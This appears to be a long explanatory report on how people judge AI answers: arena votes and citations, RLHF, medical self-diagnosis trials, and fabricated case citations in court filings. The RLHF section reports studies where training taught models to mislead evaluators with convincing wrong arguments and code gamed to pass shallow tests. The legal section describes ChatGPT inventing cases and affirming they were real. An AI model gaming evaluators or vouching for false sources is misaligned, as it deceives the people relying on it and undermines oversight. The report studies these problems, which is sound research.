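Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users don't distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations. This fits the controlled experiments in which random or invalid references reduced trust in answers only slightly, but Miroyan and colleagues' evidence is correlational. Longer answers have room for more citations of every kind, and the researchers don't describe controlling for length at this step. Some citations were also counted as irrelevant even though the claim went only slightly beyond its source, so the answers containing them may often have been right.

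Votes depended on something other than short-answer accuracy. On SimpleQA, a test of brief factual questions, ten of the LLMs scored between 89% and 93%, but their win rates in the arena ranged from 29% to 67%. A search version of GPT-4o mini answered 91.2% of the questions correctly and won 29.3% of its contests, while Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 90.6% correctly and won 66.7%. Only about a fifth of the arena's prompts were simple factual lookups, so voters may have had good reasons to prefer Gemini's recommendations or analysis. But the gap was just as wide on prompts that asked for facts or a synthesis of information.

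Voters also seem to notice substance. Miroyan and colleagues entered Gemini 2.5 Pro in a general arena with and without web search, and hid the citations so that they could not influence votes. Users showed no overall preference, but for factual lookups they favoured the version that could search. However, they may have liked its exact dates and figures without knowing whether these were correct.

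### Researchers voting in their own fields

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had 102 researchers ask questions about the scientific literature and vote on the answers. They favoured answers whose citations supported the claims and marked down those whose citations did not, but the number of citations hardly mattered. A second expert agreed with their judgments 82% of the time. In Search Arena, experts agreed with users' votes 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with 50% expected by chance.

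In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 12,249 of SciArena's comparisons. They separated the number of citations from their diversity, which is high when an answer cites many different papers and low when it keeps citing the same one. An answer whose citations were one standard deviation more diverse than its rival's was 1.8 percentage points more likely to win, while one with a similar lead in the number of citations was 3.5 points less likely.

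Zhao and colleagues found a slightly positive coefficient for the number of citations and a more clearly positive one for length. In the reanalysis, length had no significant effect. The two teams used overlapping votes but controlled for different variables. Search Arena's coefficient of 0.27 for irrelevant citations might also shrink or change sign in a different regression.

Hou and colleagues also analysed 169 comparisons from a second dataset, judged by annotators with PhDs. Some answers had citation numbers with no matching entry in the reference list, or entries that the text never cited. A one-standard-deviation increase in these mismatches lowered an answer's chance of winning by 10.1 percentage points. Judges can spot mismatches without opening a source, so the result shows that they paid attention to the answers, but not necessarily that they checked the facts.

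Expertise probably explains part of the difference between the two arenas. SciArena's answers cite papers by author and year, and a specialist may know from the author's name alone that a paper is irrelevant to the claim. Jones and colleagues found that people resisted false claims better when they were both confident and right. Access to sources explains the difference less convincingly, because Search Arena's users also had links, though researchers may have been more willing to follow them.

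The task could matter as much as expertise. People who ask about scientific literature are partly looking for references, while people who want a laptop recommendation lose little if a link is only loosely related. Zhao and colleagues also removed formatting such as bold text and gave both LLMs the same passages, which left fewer distractions. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to show the same answers to specialists and non-specialists, with and without working links.

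### How often people open the sources

Browsing records show that people rarely follow citations when nobody has asked them to judge an answer. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) covers 68,879 Google searches by 900 US adults in March 2025. About 18% of the searches produced an AI summary, and people clicked a source cited in the summary on 1% of their visits to those pages. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session on 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without one.

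Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, found that the differences held after they allowed for each person's habits and for the length and phrasing of searches. Searches that produce summaries tend to be longer and are more often phrased as questions, which could have explained some of the difference. The researchers counted clicks only on the first three sources in each summary, so the true rate may be a little above 1%.

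An experiment gives better evidence that the summaries themselves reduce clicking. Agarwal (2026) used a browser extension to remove the summaries for a random group of users. The summaries cut clicks on unpaid links to other sites by 39.8% where they appeared, and raised the number of searches without a click by 34.5%. According to ProMarket, the experiment followed more than 1,000 people for two weeks in early 2026.

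A search can succeed without a click, which search engineers call "good abandonment". For example, someone checking a shop's opening hours may need only the summary. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) describes a ranking change that increased clicks but reduced predicted good abandonment. However, the records don't distinguish someone who got the right answer from someone who left satisfied with a wrong one, so low click rates show that people rarely check sources, but not that they are usually wrong to skip them.

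Pew's 1% may also be out of date. Google says that half of the sites appearing daily in its AI search features get a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall. In *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*, Wilson-Beales (2026) reports that most of the sites he checked did not get a higher rate there, though his sample was not representative.

People seem to check chatbots' sources a little more often when asked to judge the answers, but still not often. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to assess the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. Even with ChatGPT, whose references they checked most, students pointed at about 22% and clicked about 12%. Average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5.

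Chatbots that search the web now rarely invent sources. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that 1–2% of citations were hallucinated. But a real source may not support the claim, and citations are now so common that they barely distinguish one answer from another. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), six LLMs instructed to cite their sources did so in 85–98% of answers, and how often they cited sources was a poor predictor of how often they were right.

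### How votes become a training signal

Developers also use people's preferences to train LLMs, in a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People first compare pairs of answers, as arena users do. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to answers people are likely to prefer. Finally, the LLM writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the LLM to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use a reward model because paying people to judge every answer would cost too much.

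The reward model can learn only from what the voters noticed. Suppose an LLM is right half the time, and people approve 90% of its right answers and 45% of its wrong ones, so they approve 67.5% of its answers overall. If training makes the wrong answers convincing enough that people approve 70% of them, overall approval rises to 80%. To reach 80% through accuracy alone, the LLM would have to be right about 78% of the time. Training will favour whichever improvement is easier to find, and on hard questions it may well be easier to make answers more convincing than to make more of them correct.

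Votes can influence LLMs even without RLHF. Arena shares conversations with developers, after removing identifying details, and lets them test unreleased models under code names. A developer can enter several versions and release the one that wins most often.

### What happened when researchers tried it

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared two small LLMs before and after this kind of training. One answered two-option questions about long passages and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs. The researchers paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge whether the outputs were correct, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

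| Task and source of the reward | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Questions: judgments of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions: arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming: two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. In the first row, evaluators did worse than chance after the training. They spent slightly longer on each program than before the training, so they were not trying less hard.

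Training made the LLMs' errors harder to see. Before it, the question-answering LLM sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, a contradiction that may have warned some of Kim and colleagues' participants. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. The programs became harder to read but more likely to pass the simple tests that evaluators wrote. In one case, the trained LLM's program passed every test an evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the full set. The program the LLM wrote before this training passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the evaluators' first test.

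The programming result is weaker evidence about votes than it may seem. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this reward because their evaluators relied on similar checks. When they rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often, so the problem was the reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

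### What has changed since

The LLMs in that study had about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and are now far out of date. So is training that relies so heavily on approval. Arenas have started to correct for style. *Arena-Rank*, from LMArena (now Arena), includes code for a style-controlled leaderboard, which estimates how features such as length affect the scores and removes that effect. When Miroyan and colleagues controlled for length and citations, the scores of competing LLMs moved closer together. If longer answers are more complete, the correction can also remove credit for real quality, and it doesn't help a developer who trains on the uncorrected votes.

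Developers also rely heavily on verifiable rewards, which come from a program that checks the output, for example by running code or comparing a final number with the known solution. Wen and colleagues' results support this approach, but their two simple tests were also a verifiable reward, and training on them produced misleading programs because the tests checked too little.

Most everyday questions have no such test. For these, developers can train for factuality by rewarding claims that a trusted source supports or answers that admit uncertainty. They often use another LLM as the judge, which can introduce its own errors. Hou and colleagues tested four LLM judges that could not open the cited sources. Unlike the human judges, none of the four significantly penalised mismatched references, and three favoured longer answers in the same dataset. The LLM judges did penalise references with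 scrambled titles or wrong years. But when the researchers swapped the links between references, so that each title led to the wrong page, only two judges responded significantly, and the effect was small.

The extent of the problem in 2026 models is uncertain. It has probably shrunk most in mathematics and code, where answers can be checked thoroughly, and least in advice and open-ended explanation, where training still relies heavily on people's approval. Jones and colleagues' results with GPT-5 suggest that an LLM can flatter less and still make wrong answers convincing. Measuring the problem directly would require comparing how well people judge the same LLM's answers before and after training, but for closed models only the developer has both versions.

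## Using chatbots for medical self-diagnosis

Someone who asks a chatbot about a sudden headache has to describe the symptoms, judge the reply and decide where to go for help. A mistake at any step can stop them from benefiting from good advice. Testing an LLM on complete case descriptions measures its medical knowledge, but only tests with people can show whether it helps them decide.

### How people did with a chatbot's help

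In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine being the patient in one or two of ten scenarios. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered.

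The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly web search or their own knowledge.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using an LLM | Below 34.5% | Below 44.2% |
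| Control group | Significantly better than people using an LLM | No significant difference from people using an LLM |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using LLMs, which implies that the control group's rate was no more than about 48%. Across all groups, people chose the right care 43% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

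On their project page, Bean and colleagues conclude that people are better off with online searches or their own judgment than with chatbots. The trial supports this for naming conditions, but the control group did no better at deciding where to seek care. Participants judged imaginary symptoms for £2.25, so they may have tried less hard than a worried patient would. That applied equally to the control group, so it probably affects the overall scores more than the difference between groups.

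### Where the right answers were lost

Some of the loss happened because the LLMs received incomplete information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant added more symptoms later. The LLMs mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all conversations, depending on the model, compared with 94.9% when they were given the full scenario.

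On average, the LLMs named a relevant condition about 26 percentage points less often in conversation with participants than when given the full scenario. Participants' final lists included one at least 34 points less often than that. In many cases, then, the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition but the participant left it out.

Participants would have scored better by relying on the chatbot more, so too much trust can't explain this result. If they had copied every condition it mentioned, about two thirds of their lists would have included a relevant one, well above the control group's rate. The scoring does favour copying, because a list needed only one relevant condition and wrong ones were not penalised.

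Participants were also poor at choosing between the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were right. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, and 38.7% of these were right, compared with about 34% if they had picked from the suggestions at random. Participants therefore seem to have dropped right and wrong suggestions at similar rates, relying too little on the right ones and too much on the wrong ones.

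The trial doesn't show what guided participants' choices, because the researchers didn't vary how the answers looked. One participant explained a decision by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident", which fits the experiments on stated confidence. Another held back some information and used it to test the chatbot's suggestions. The LLMs' answers were sometimes inconsistent, which made it hard to know what to believe. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

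Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with LLMs playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. Their scores on each scenario also did not predict how real people would do on it. A developer who tested a health chatbot only on simulated patients could therefore miss most of the problem.

The three LLMs were already available in 2024, and newer ones know more medicine. But the LLMs' lack of knowledge wasn't the main reason people failed to name the right condition. That lack probably mattered more for the choice of care, which the LLMs got wrong 44% of the time even when given the full scenario.

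### Whether readers can tell accurate medical answers from inaccurate ones

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, had people judge finished answers instead of chatting with a chatbot. They took 150 questions that patients had posted on HealthTap, where doctors reply, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians rated the accuracy of GPT-3's answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low. In the main experiment, 96 people each judged ten answers without knowing whether a doctor or an AI had written them.

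| | Accurate AI answers | Inaccurate AI answers | Doctors' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Willingness to follow the advice (1 to 5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| Ease of understanding (1 to 5) | 4.58 | 4.48 | 3.97 |

Readers judged accurate AI answers valid only 8 percentage points more often than inaccurate ones. Their trust in the two differed by 0.2 points, a small effect given how much the ratings varied. The differences in willingness to follow the advice could all be due to chance.

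The ratings of the doctors' answers fit the claim that trust follows surface quality. Readers found the AI's answers, accurate or not, much easier to understand than the doctors' and trusted them at least as much. Length can't be the reason, since all three kinds of answer averaged 40 to 47 words. Many of the doctors' replies were hurried, and one about taping fingers is full of typing errors. But the researchers didn't vary ease of understanding, so other differences between the answers could also have affected trust.

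The title's claim that people "over trust" the AI is harder to establish. An answer counted as inaccurate if most of the physicians rated it "maybe" or worse, so some of these answers were doubtful rather than plainly wrong. Another group of physicians rated the AI's and the doctors' answers without knowing the source and found no significant difference in accuracy. Readers who trusted the two about equally may therefore have been right on average, though they couldn't tell which of the AI's answers to doubt.

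The two studies suggest that people struggle to tell good medical advice from bad. Shekar and colleagues' readers accepted nearly everything, while Bean and colleagues' participants left many correct suggestions out of their lists. A warning that lowered trust in all the advice might have protected some of Shekar's readers, but it would probably have made the lists in Bean's study worse.

### A tool that improved decisions

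*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that a digital tool can improve people's choice of care. In March 2024, 600 people in Germany read a description of symptoms that a real patient had written while deciding whether to seek help. They chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care, then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app that asks structured questions, and chose again.

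The share of correct choices rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada's advice but was essentially unchanged with ChatGPT's (54.8% to 54.2%). Participants saw screenshots of advice the tools had already produced, so neither result depended on how well they described symptoms or answered questions.

Even the Ada group missed much of the benefit. Among people whose first choice was wrong and who then received correct advice, only 37% switched to it. Ada had handled 19 of the 27 cases correctly in earlier research, so people who always followed it would have scored around 70%.

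The researchers also interviewed 24 people. Some considered Ada trustworthy because it draws on a medical knowledge base, and worried about the general data behind ChatGPT. They were judging the tools by how they were built, rather than by polish or track record. In this trial, the tool they considered trustworthy also happened to be the more useful one.

### Chatbots that ask the questions

If people leave out important symptoms, a chatbot can ask about them, as a doctor would. Google tested this in its Fitbit app between June 2025 and April 2026, randomly assigning 13,917 people with real symptoms to one of five chatbots (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026, *SymptomAI*). One let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do, while the other four had to gather more information before listing possible diagnoses.

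The researchers counted a chatbot's answer as accurate if its top five suggestions included the diagnosis that the participant later reported receiving from a health professional. The four interviewing chatbots were accurate 72% to 78% of the time and, on average, about 28% more accurate than the one that let users lead. Chatbots that made up their own questions did about as well as those using the standard questions that medical students learn.

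Breda and colleagues also found the AI's lists more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same conversations. Those clinicians couldn't ask their own questions or examine anyone, so this doesn't show that the chatbot would be more accurate than a doctor at an appointment. The researchers didn't measure what users did with the lists either. Interviewing users addresses the first problem in Bean and colleagues' trial, missing information, but a user with five possible diagnoses still has to decide which to take seriously, and a longer list may make that harder.

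Other recent studies with people have mostly measured whether participants liked the help. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 130 people preferred a chatbot that asked for context over an ordinary one. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) reports an experiment offered to 5,960 US adults in the Google Health app. People who used a structured chatbot to prepare for an appointment more often felt ready and knew what to ask than those who used a basic one. Clinicians judged the structured conversations more comprehensive and the two kinds about equally safe. These results are better evidence than satisfaction alone, but they don't show whether the appointments went better.

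Another Google chatbot took medical histories from 98 clinic patients while physicians watched. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), the physicians never had to stop a conversation on the safety grounds set in advance, but they stepped in to correct or supplement up to six conversations. The researchers did not compare these patients with others who gave their histories in the usual way. Even with no stops in 98 conversations, the true rate of conversations that need stopping could be as high as about 3%, which would mean many unsafe conversations for a product with millions of users and no physician watching.

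### Testing ChatGPT Health alone

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for medical questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi et al., 2026) tested its triage, meaning its judgment of how urgently someone needs care. The study involved no real patients. Clinicians wrote 60 cases, and the researchers gave the chatbot 16 versions of each, changing details such as the patient's race or whether a relative had played down the symptoms.

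ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than necessary in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%). For cases that people could safely monitor at home, it recommended more care than necessary in 65% of responses, usually by suggesting a routine appointment. It did much better on cases of intermediate urgency.

The 52% comes from only four cases, two versions each of a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In 128 other responses about well-known emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis, ChatGPT Health never underestimated the urgency. It seems to recognise well-known emergencies but sometimes misses those where the danger lies in how the illness is developing.

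The chatbot's crisis messages were erratic. When a patient mentioned thoughts of taking a lot of pills, a banner linking to a suicide helpline appeared in all 16 responses. When Ramaswamy and colleagues added normal laboratory results, which are irrelevant to the risk, it appeared in none. They point out that users can't learn when to rely on such an unpredictable safeguard.

OpenAI told the medical magazine Pulse that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. That objection has some support. The researchers made the chatbot pick one of four letters, from monitoring at home (A) to the emergency department (D), and forbade it to ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, put the same cases to six other LLMs from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and changed the format:

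| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies rated as less urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with the original instructions | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient would put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient would put it | One letter | 21% |

The LLMs looked worse when they answered in free text, although OpenAI's objection might suggest the opposite. But for every emergency they "missed" in free text, the graders had scored the advice as care within 24 to 48 hours. In the ketoacidosis case without test results, the LLMs typically told the patient to check their blood sugar, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the reading was high. The graders had to reduce this advice to a single letter and usually chose C, care within 24 to 48 hours. A doctor who reviewed a sample of the answers judged most of them safe.

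Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, so their results don't refute the original finding. But they do make the 52% a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health fails in use. Conditional advice is safe only if patients check the reading and act on it, and neither study could show whether they would. Bean and colleagues' participants often failed to use correct information available to them.

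Newer products still differ considerably when researchers test them without users. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (November 2026) found that ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency of high-risk breathing problems in 8% of responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. Each figure is based on only 50 responses. *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, Irish Times, 2026) describes a test of five popular chatbots in which a fifth of the answers were highly problematic.

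Users can't rely on a chatbot to say when it is unsure. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), chatbots rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of responses, including all 23 in which they underestimated an emergency. Like the uniform polish in the earlier calculation, confidence that hardly varies gives users almost no information about which answers are wrong.

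### Reported harm and benefit

Individual cases show that following a chatbot's medical advice can do serious harm. In *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, Illingworth describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After reading on ChatGPT that bromide could replace it, he ate sodium bromide instead of table salt for three months. He arrived at hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, began to hallucinate and stayed for three weeks. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range.

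The man had studied nutrition at college and saw the diet as an experiment on himself, so his limited knowledge may have made him bolder. When Illingworth put the man's question to four chatbots in October 2026, none repeated the mistake. However, their answers still left out information, and a reader has no way to see what is missing.

There are also reports of chatbots helping patients, such as a 2023 news story, cited by Bean and colleagues, that ChatGPT had identified the cause of a child's chronic pain after 17 doctors had failed to. In *More than Decision Support* (2026), 25 patients in China kept diaries of how they used LLMs before and after medical visits, and some used the LLMs to spot signs that they needed care. These accounts show how a chatbot can help, but neither they nor the bromide case can be used to estimate how often chatbots help or harm. Newspapers report the dramatic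 cases, and few people hear about a patient who got sound advice and stayed at home.

Systematic evidence is scarce. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review from October 2026, describes a study in which evaluators judged only 31% of 94 ChatGPT answers correct when the questions contained incomplete information. The review notes that the study did not measure misdiagnosis or delayed treatment in patients, so it shows potential for harm rather than actual harm. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, another October 2026 review, found four eligible studies of tools that patients use before contacting a doctor, all of which tested older, rule-based tools rather than LLMs.

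No one can say with much confidence whether medical chatbots do more good than harm. So many people use them that even rare errors probably hurt many people, and small improvements could help many more. The number of harmful cases alone isn't enough to judge their overall effect, because people also make mistakes without a chatbot.

### The right comparison for someone without a doctor

Some people turn to chatbots because they can't afford or reach a doctor. GMJ News' *Why Patients Turn to AI Chatbots for Health Advice* (2026) reports on a commentary in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* that treats growing reliance on chatbots as a sign of poor access to care. A chatbot is worse than a good doctor, but for these people it matters more whether it is better than their own judgment, a web search or a symptom app.

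*Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, a review of triage studies, provides a rough comparison. People without help chose the right level of care 47% to 62% of the time, and LLMs tested alone were right 58% to 76% of the time. Symptom apps ranged from 12% to 90%, so the choice of app matters a lot. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* notes that web search results are often fragmented and can emphasize severe but unlikely conditions, which makes some people more anxious.

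An LLM's advantage over unaided people may shrink when people use it. Suppose someone who chooses the right level of care 55% of the time alone asks a tool that is right 75% of the time. Suppose also that they switch to the tool's answer in only 37% of the cases where they disagree, as the Ada group did when their own answer was wrong, and can't tell its good advice from its bad. If the tool's errors are unrelated to theirs, they will correct about 12 mistakes per 100 decisions and introduce about five new ones. They will then be right roughly 62% of the time, missing nearly two thirds of the improvement they would get by always following the tool.

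If only average accuracy mattered, this person should rely on the tool more. But a missed emergency can be fatal, while a needless appointment wastes time and money, so a tool that is right more often could still be more dangerous if it misses more emergencies. People without access to care are also less likely to have a professional catch the tool's error later.

Bean and colleagues' trial, whose control group is close to the right comparison, found no advantage from chatbots in choosing where to seek care. Kopka and colleagues also found no advantage from ChatGPT, though both teams tested old models. Breda and colleagues studied newer systems, as did Ramaswamy and colleagues, but neither team measured whether people's own decisions improved.

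Triage accuracy may also be the wrong outcome to measure for people who can't easily follow advice to see a doctor. They may benefit more from learning how to treat a minor illness or when an expensive emergency visit is worth it. Testing this would require randomly assigning people with real symptoms and no regular doctor to use either a chatbot or their usual sources, then tracking their health. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) shows that part of this is feasible, since it randomly gave outpatients access to a chatbot and tracked their spending and later visits. But those patients were already seeing a doctor, and a fall in visits could mean they avoided unnecessary care or missed care they needed.

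## Fabricated citations in court filings

Unlike many patients, lawyers can usually check what a chatbot tells them. When an LLM cites a precedent, they can look it up in a legal database and read it. Yet by November 2026 a researcher had counted more than 2,300 court cases in which someone relied on false AI output, usually a citation to a case that does not exist. These cases show what people did when money, reputation or liberty was at stake, which few experiments can do.

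### Mata v. Avianca

The first well-known case began with a passenger's injury claim against the airline Avianca. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of such cases, describes how the passenger's lawyers in New York used ChatGPT for legal research. They said their research subscription gave them too little access to federal cases. Their brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*.

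One of the lawyers had enough doubt to ask ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, and it said yes. When he asked about the others, it said they were real too and could be found in LexisNexis and Westlaw, the two main commercial databases of US law. He didn't check either one. ChatGPT's answers were not independent confirmation, because ChatGPT had also invented the cases.

When Avianca's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the passenger's lawyers stood by them and filed what they said were copies of the opinions. ChatGPT had also written those, and they contained more invented citations. In June 2023 Judge Castel found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith and ordered them and their firm to pay $5,000.

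Castel attached the fake *Varghese* opinion to his ruling, watermarked to warn readers against citing it. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), both Westlaw and Lexis then loaded its full text and turned its citations into links, some of which led to other fake cases. Both databases removed the text within a few days, but until then a lawyer who searched either one for *Varghese* could have found it.

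### Why a made-up case convinces

A US case citation follows a strict pattern. "*Vela v. City of Houston*, 276 F.3d 659 (5th Cir. 2001)" means the case starts on page 659 of volume 276 of the *Federal Reporter*, third series, and was decided by the Fifth Circuit in 2001. An LLM trained on many such strings can easily produce another with a plausible court and date, and nothing in the string shows whether the case is on that page. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, mention a brief from before LLMs were common that gave *Vela*'s volume as 216. The people who wrote it had missed the error, and few readers would spot it without looking the case up.

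The content can be just as convincing. The invented opinions in *Mata* involved real airlines, carried the names of real judges and included quotations on the right point of law. An invented precedent may even suit an argument better than a real one, because an LLM asked for support can write a case to fit, while real cases often have awkward facts that a lawyer has to explain away.

Liu and colleagues say that invented citations were extremely rare before generative AI. A well-formed citation was then very strong evidence that the case existed, and judges could concentrate on whether it supported the argument. LLMs produce false citations that look exactly like real ones, so a well-formed citation is now weaker evidence that the case exists, just as polished writing is now a weaker sign of accuracy.

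Liu and colleagues, who work at Princeton, divide the errors into five types:

| Error | What is wrong | What it takes to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | The case appears nowhere | A database search |
| Name mismatch | The citation leads to a different case | A database search |
| Incorrect pincite | The cited page does not contain the quotation or support the point | The opinion, with official page numbers |
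| Misquotation | The quoted words are not in the opinion | The opinion |
| Misrepresentation | A real, correctly cited case does not support the claim | The opinion, and an understanding of it |

A lawyer who only confirms that each case exists will miss the last three. Even the name mismatch can go unnoticed, because Westlaw and Lexis have occasionally linked a fake case to the real one with the same citation. A hurried reader may well take a working link as proof that the cited case is real.

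Errors that are harder to detect may be growing more common in court filings. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the Fifth Circuit's observation in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law.

### Who gets caught

In 2025, Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher in Paris, started a database of decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. He also includes some decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed, which he calls a judgment call. He doesn't try to cover every fake citation, and an entry may record only a warning.

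The database listed 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). It had 1,398 in early May 2026 and 2,184 on 10 October. Robert (2026) reported the latest count, 2,334, on 23 November in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

Most of the people in the database had no lawyer. Vaquill, a legal data company, downloaded it in October and counted 1,492 US entries, of which 885 involved self-represented litigants and 587 involved lawyers. The entries involving lawyers rose from four in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. In Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) provisionally classifies 64% of entries as involving people without lawyers and 18% as involving lawyers or law firms. Lee warns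 that these shares don't show which group makes more errors, and that some entries may not involve AI at all.

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn looked up the firms involved in 114 US cases from Charlotin's database, dated June 2023 to October 2025. Of the 129 firms and government offices, 50% were solo practices and another 40% had between two and 25 lawyers. The lawyer at fault represented the plaintiff in 56% of cases and the defendant in 31%.

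Lawyers at small firms have fewer colleagues to catch a mistake and less money for research tools, so they may well be more at risk. But Pfefferkorn's figures can't establish this unless we also know what share of court filings small firms produce. Large firms may also make similar errors but catch them before filing.

For people without a lawyer, a chatbot may be the only legal help they can afford. They are also less able to check its advice, since many US opinions are available only in databases that charge for access. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders et al., 2025) reports three experiments, with 288 participants in total, on how such advice appeals to lay people. When participants didn't know who had written the advice, they were more willing to act on an LLM's than on a lawyer's. Yet in the third experiment, they could tell the two apart more often than chance.

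The result resembles the medical experiment in which readers who didn't know the source trusted AI answers at least as much as doctors' answers. Schneiders and colleagues discuss the complexity of the language, a surface quality, as a possible reason. But they measured what people said they would do and did not compare good advice with bad, so the preference could have been reasonable.

### When a judge or arbitrator relies on a fake case

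A filing's author, the opponent and the judge each have a chance to catch a fabricated case. In *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* (Land, 2026), the Georgia Supreme Court describes how false citations still reached a judge's ruling. Payne was serving a life sentence for murder and had asked for a new trial. The prosecutor used AI to draft briefs opposing her request and a proposed order for the judge to sign, and verified none of the AI's citations.

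The judge adopted much of the draft in a September 2025 order denying the request. The order contained at least nine citations to cases that did not exist or did not support the point. The prosecutor's brief to the Georgia Supreme Court then cited more cases for points they did not support. When the justices asked about the order at a hearing in March 2026, she said she did not believe the citations had been in her version. Nine days later, she acknowledged using AI for the briefs and the proposed order.

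The court suspended her from practising before it for six months and required 12 hours of extra training. It also cancelled the trial judge's order and told the judge to issue a new one that neither side's lawyers had written. The justices disagreed only about whether to admonish the district attorney's office too. Two thought that its apology and new policies were enough, and that a district attorney has to be able to rely on her staff.

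The trial judge may not have known that AI was involved, in which case the judge was trusting a prosecutor who had trusted the AI. Each person who passes on a citation without checking it makes it more credible to the next, and once it appears in a court order, it looks like settled law.

Fewer people were in a position to catch errors in a Québec arbitration. The Québec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026) concerned a care provider that sought about $1.2 million for a period when its beds were available but empty. The contract gave it 90 days to file a formal dispute, but nearly three years had passed. The provider argued that Québec law does not allow a contract to shorten the legal time limit. In August 2025 the arbitrator rejected the claim in confident legal prose, saying that strict deadlines promote predictability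 and stability and that the case law supported them.

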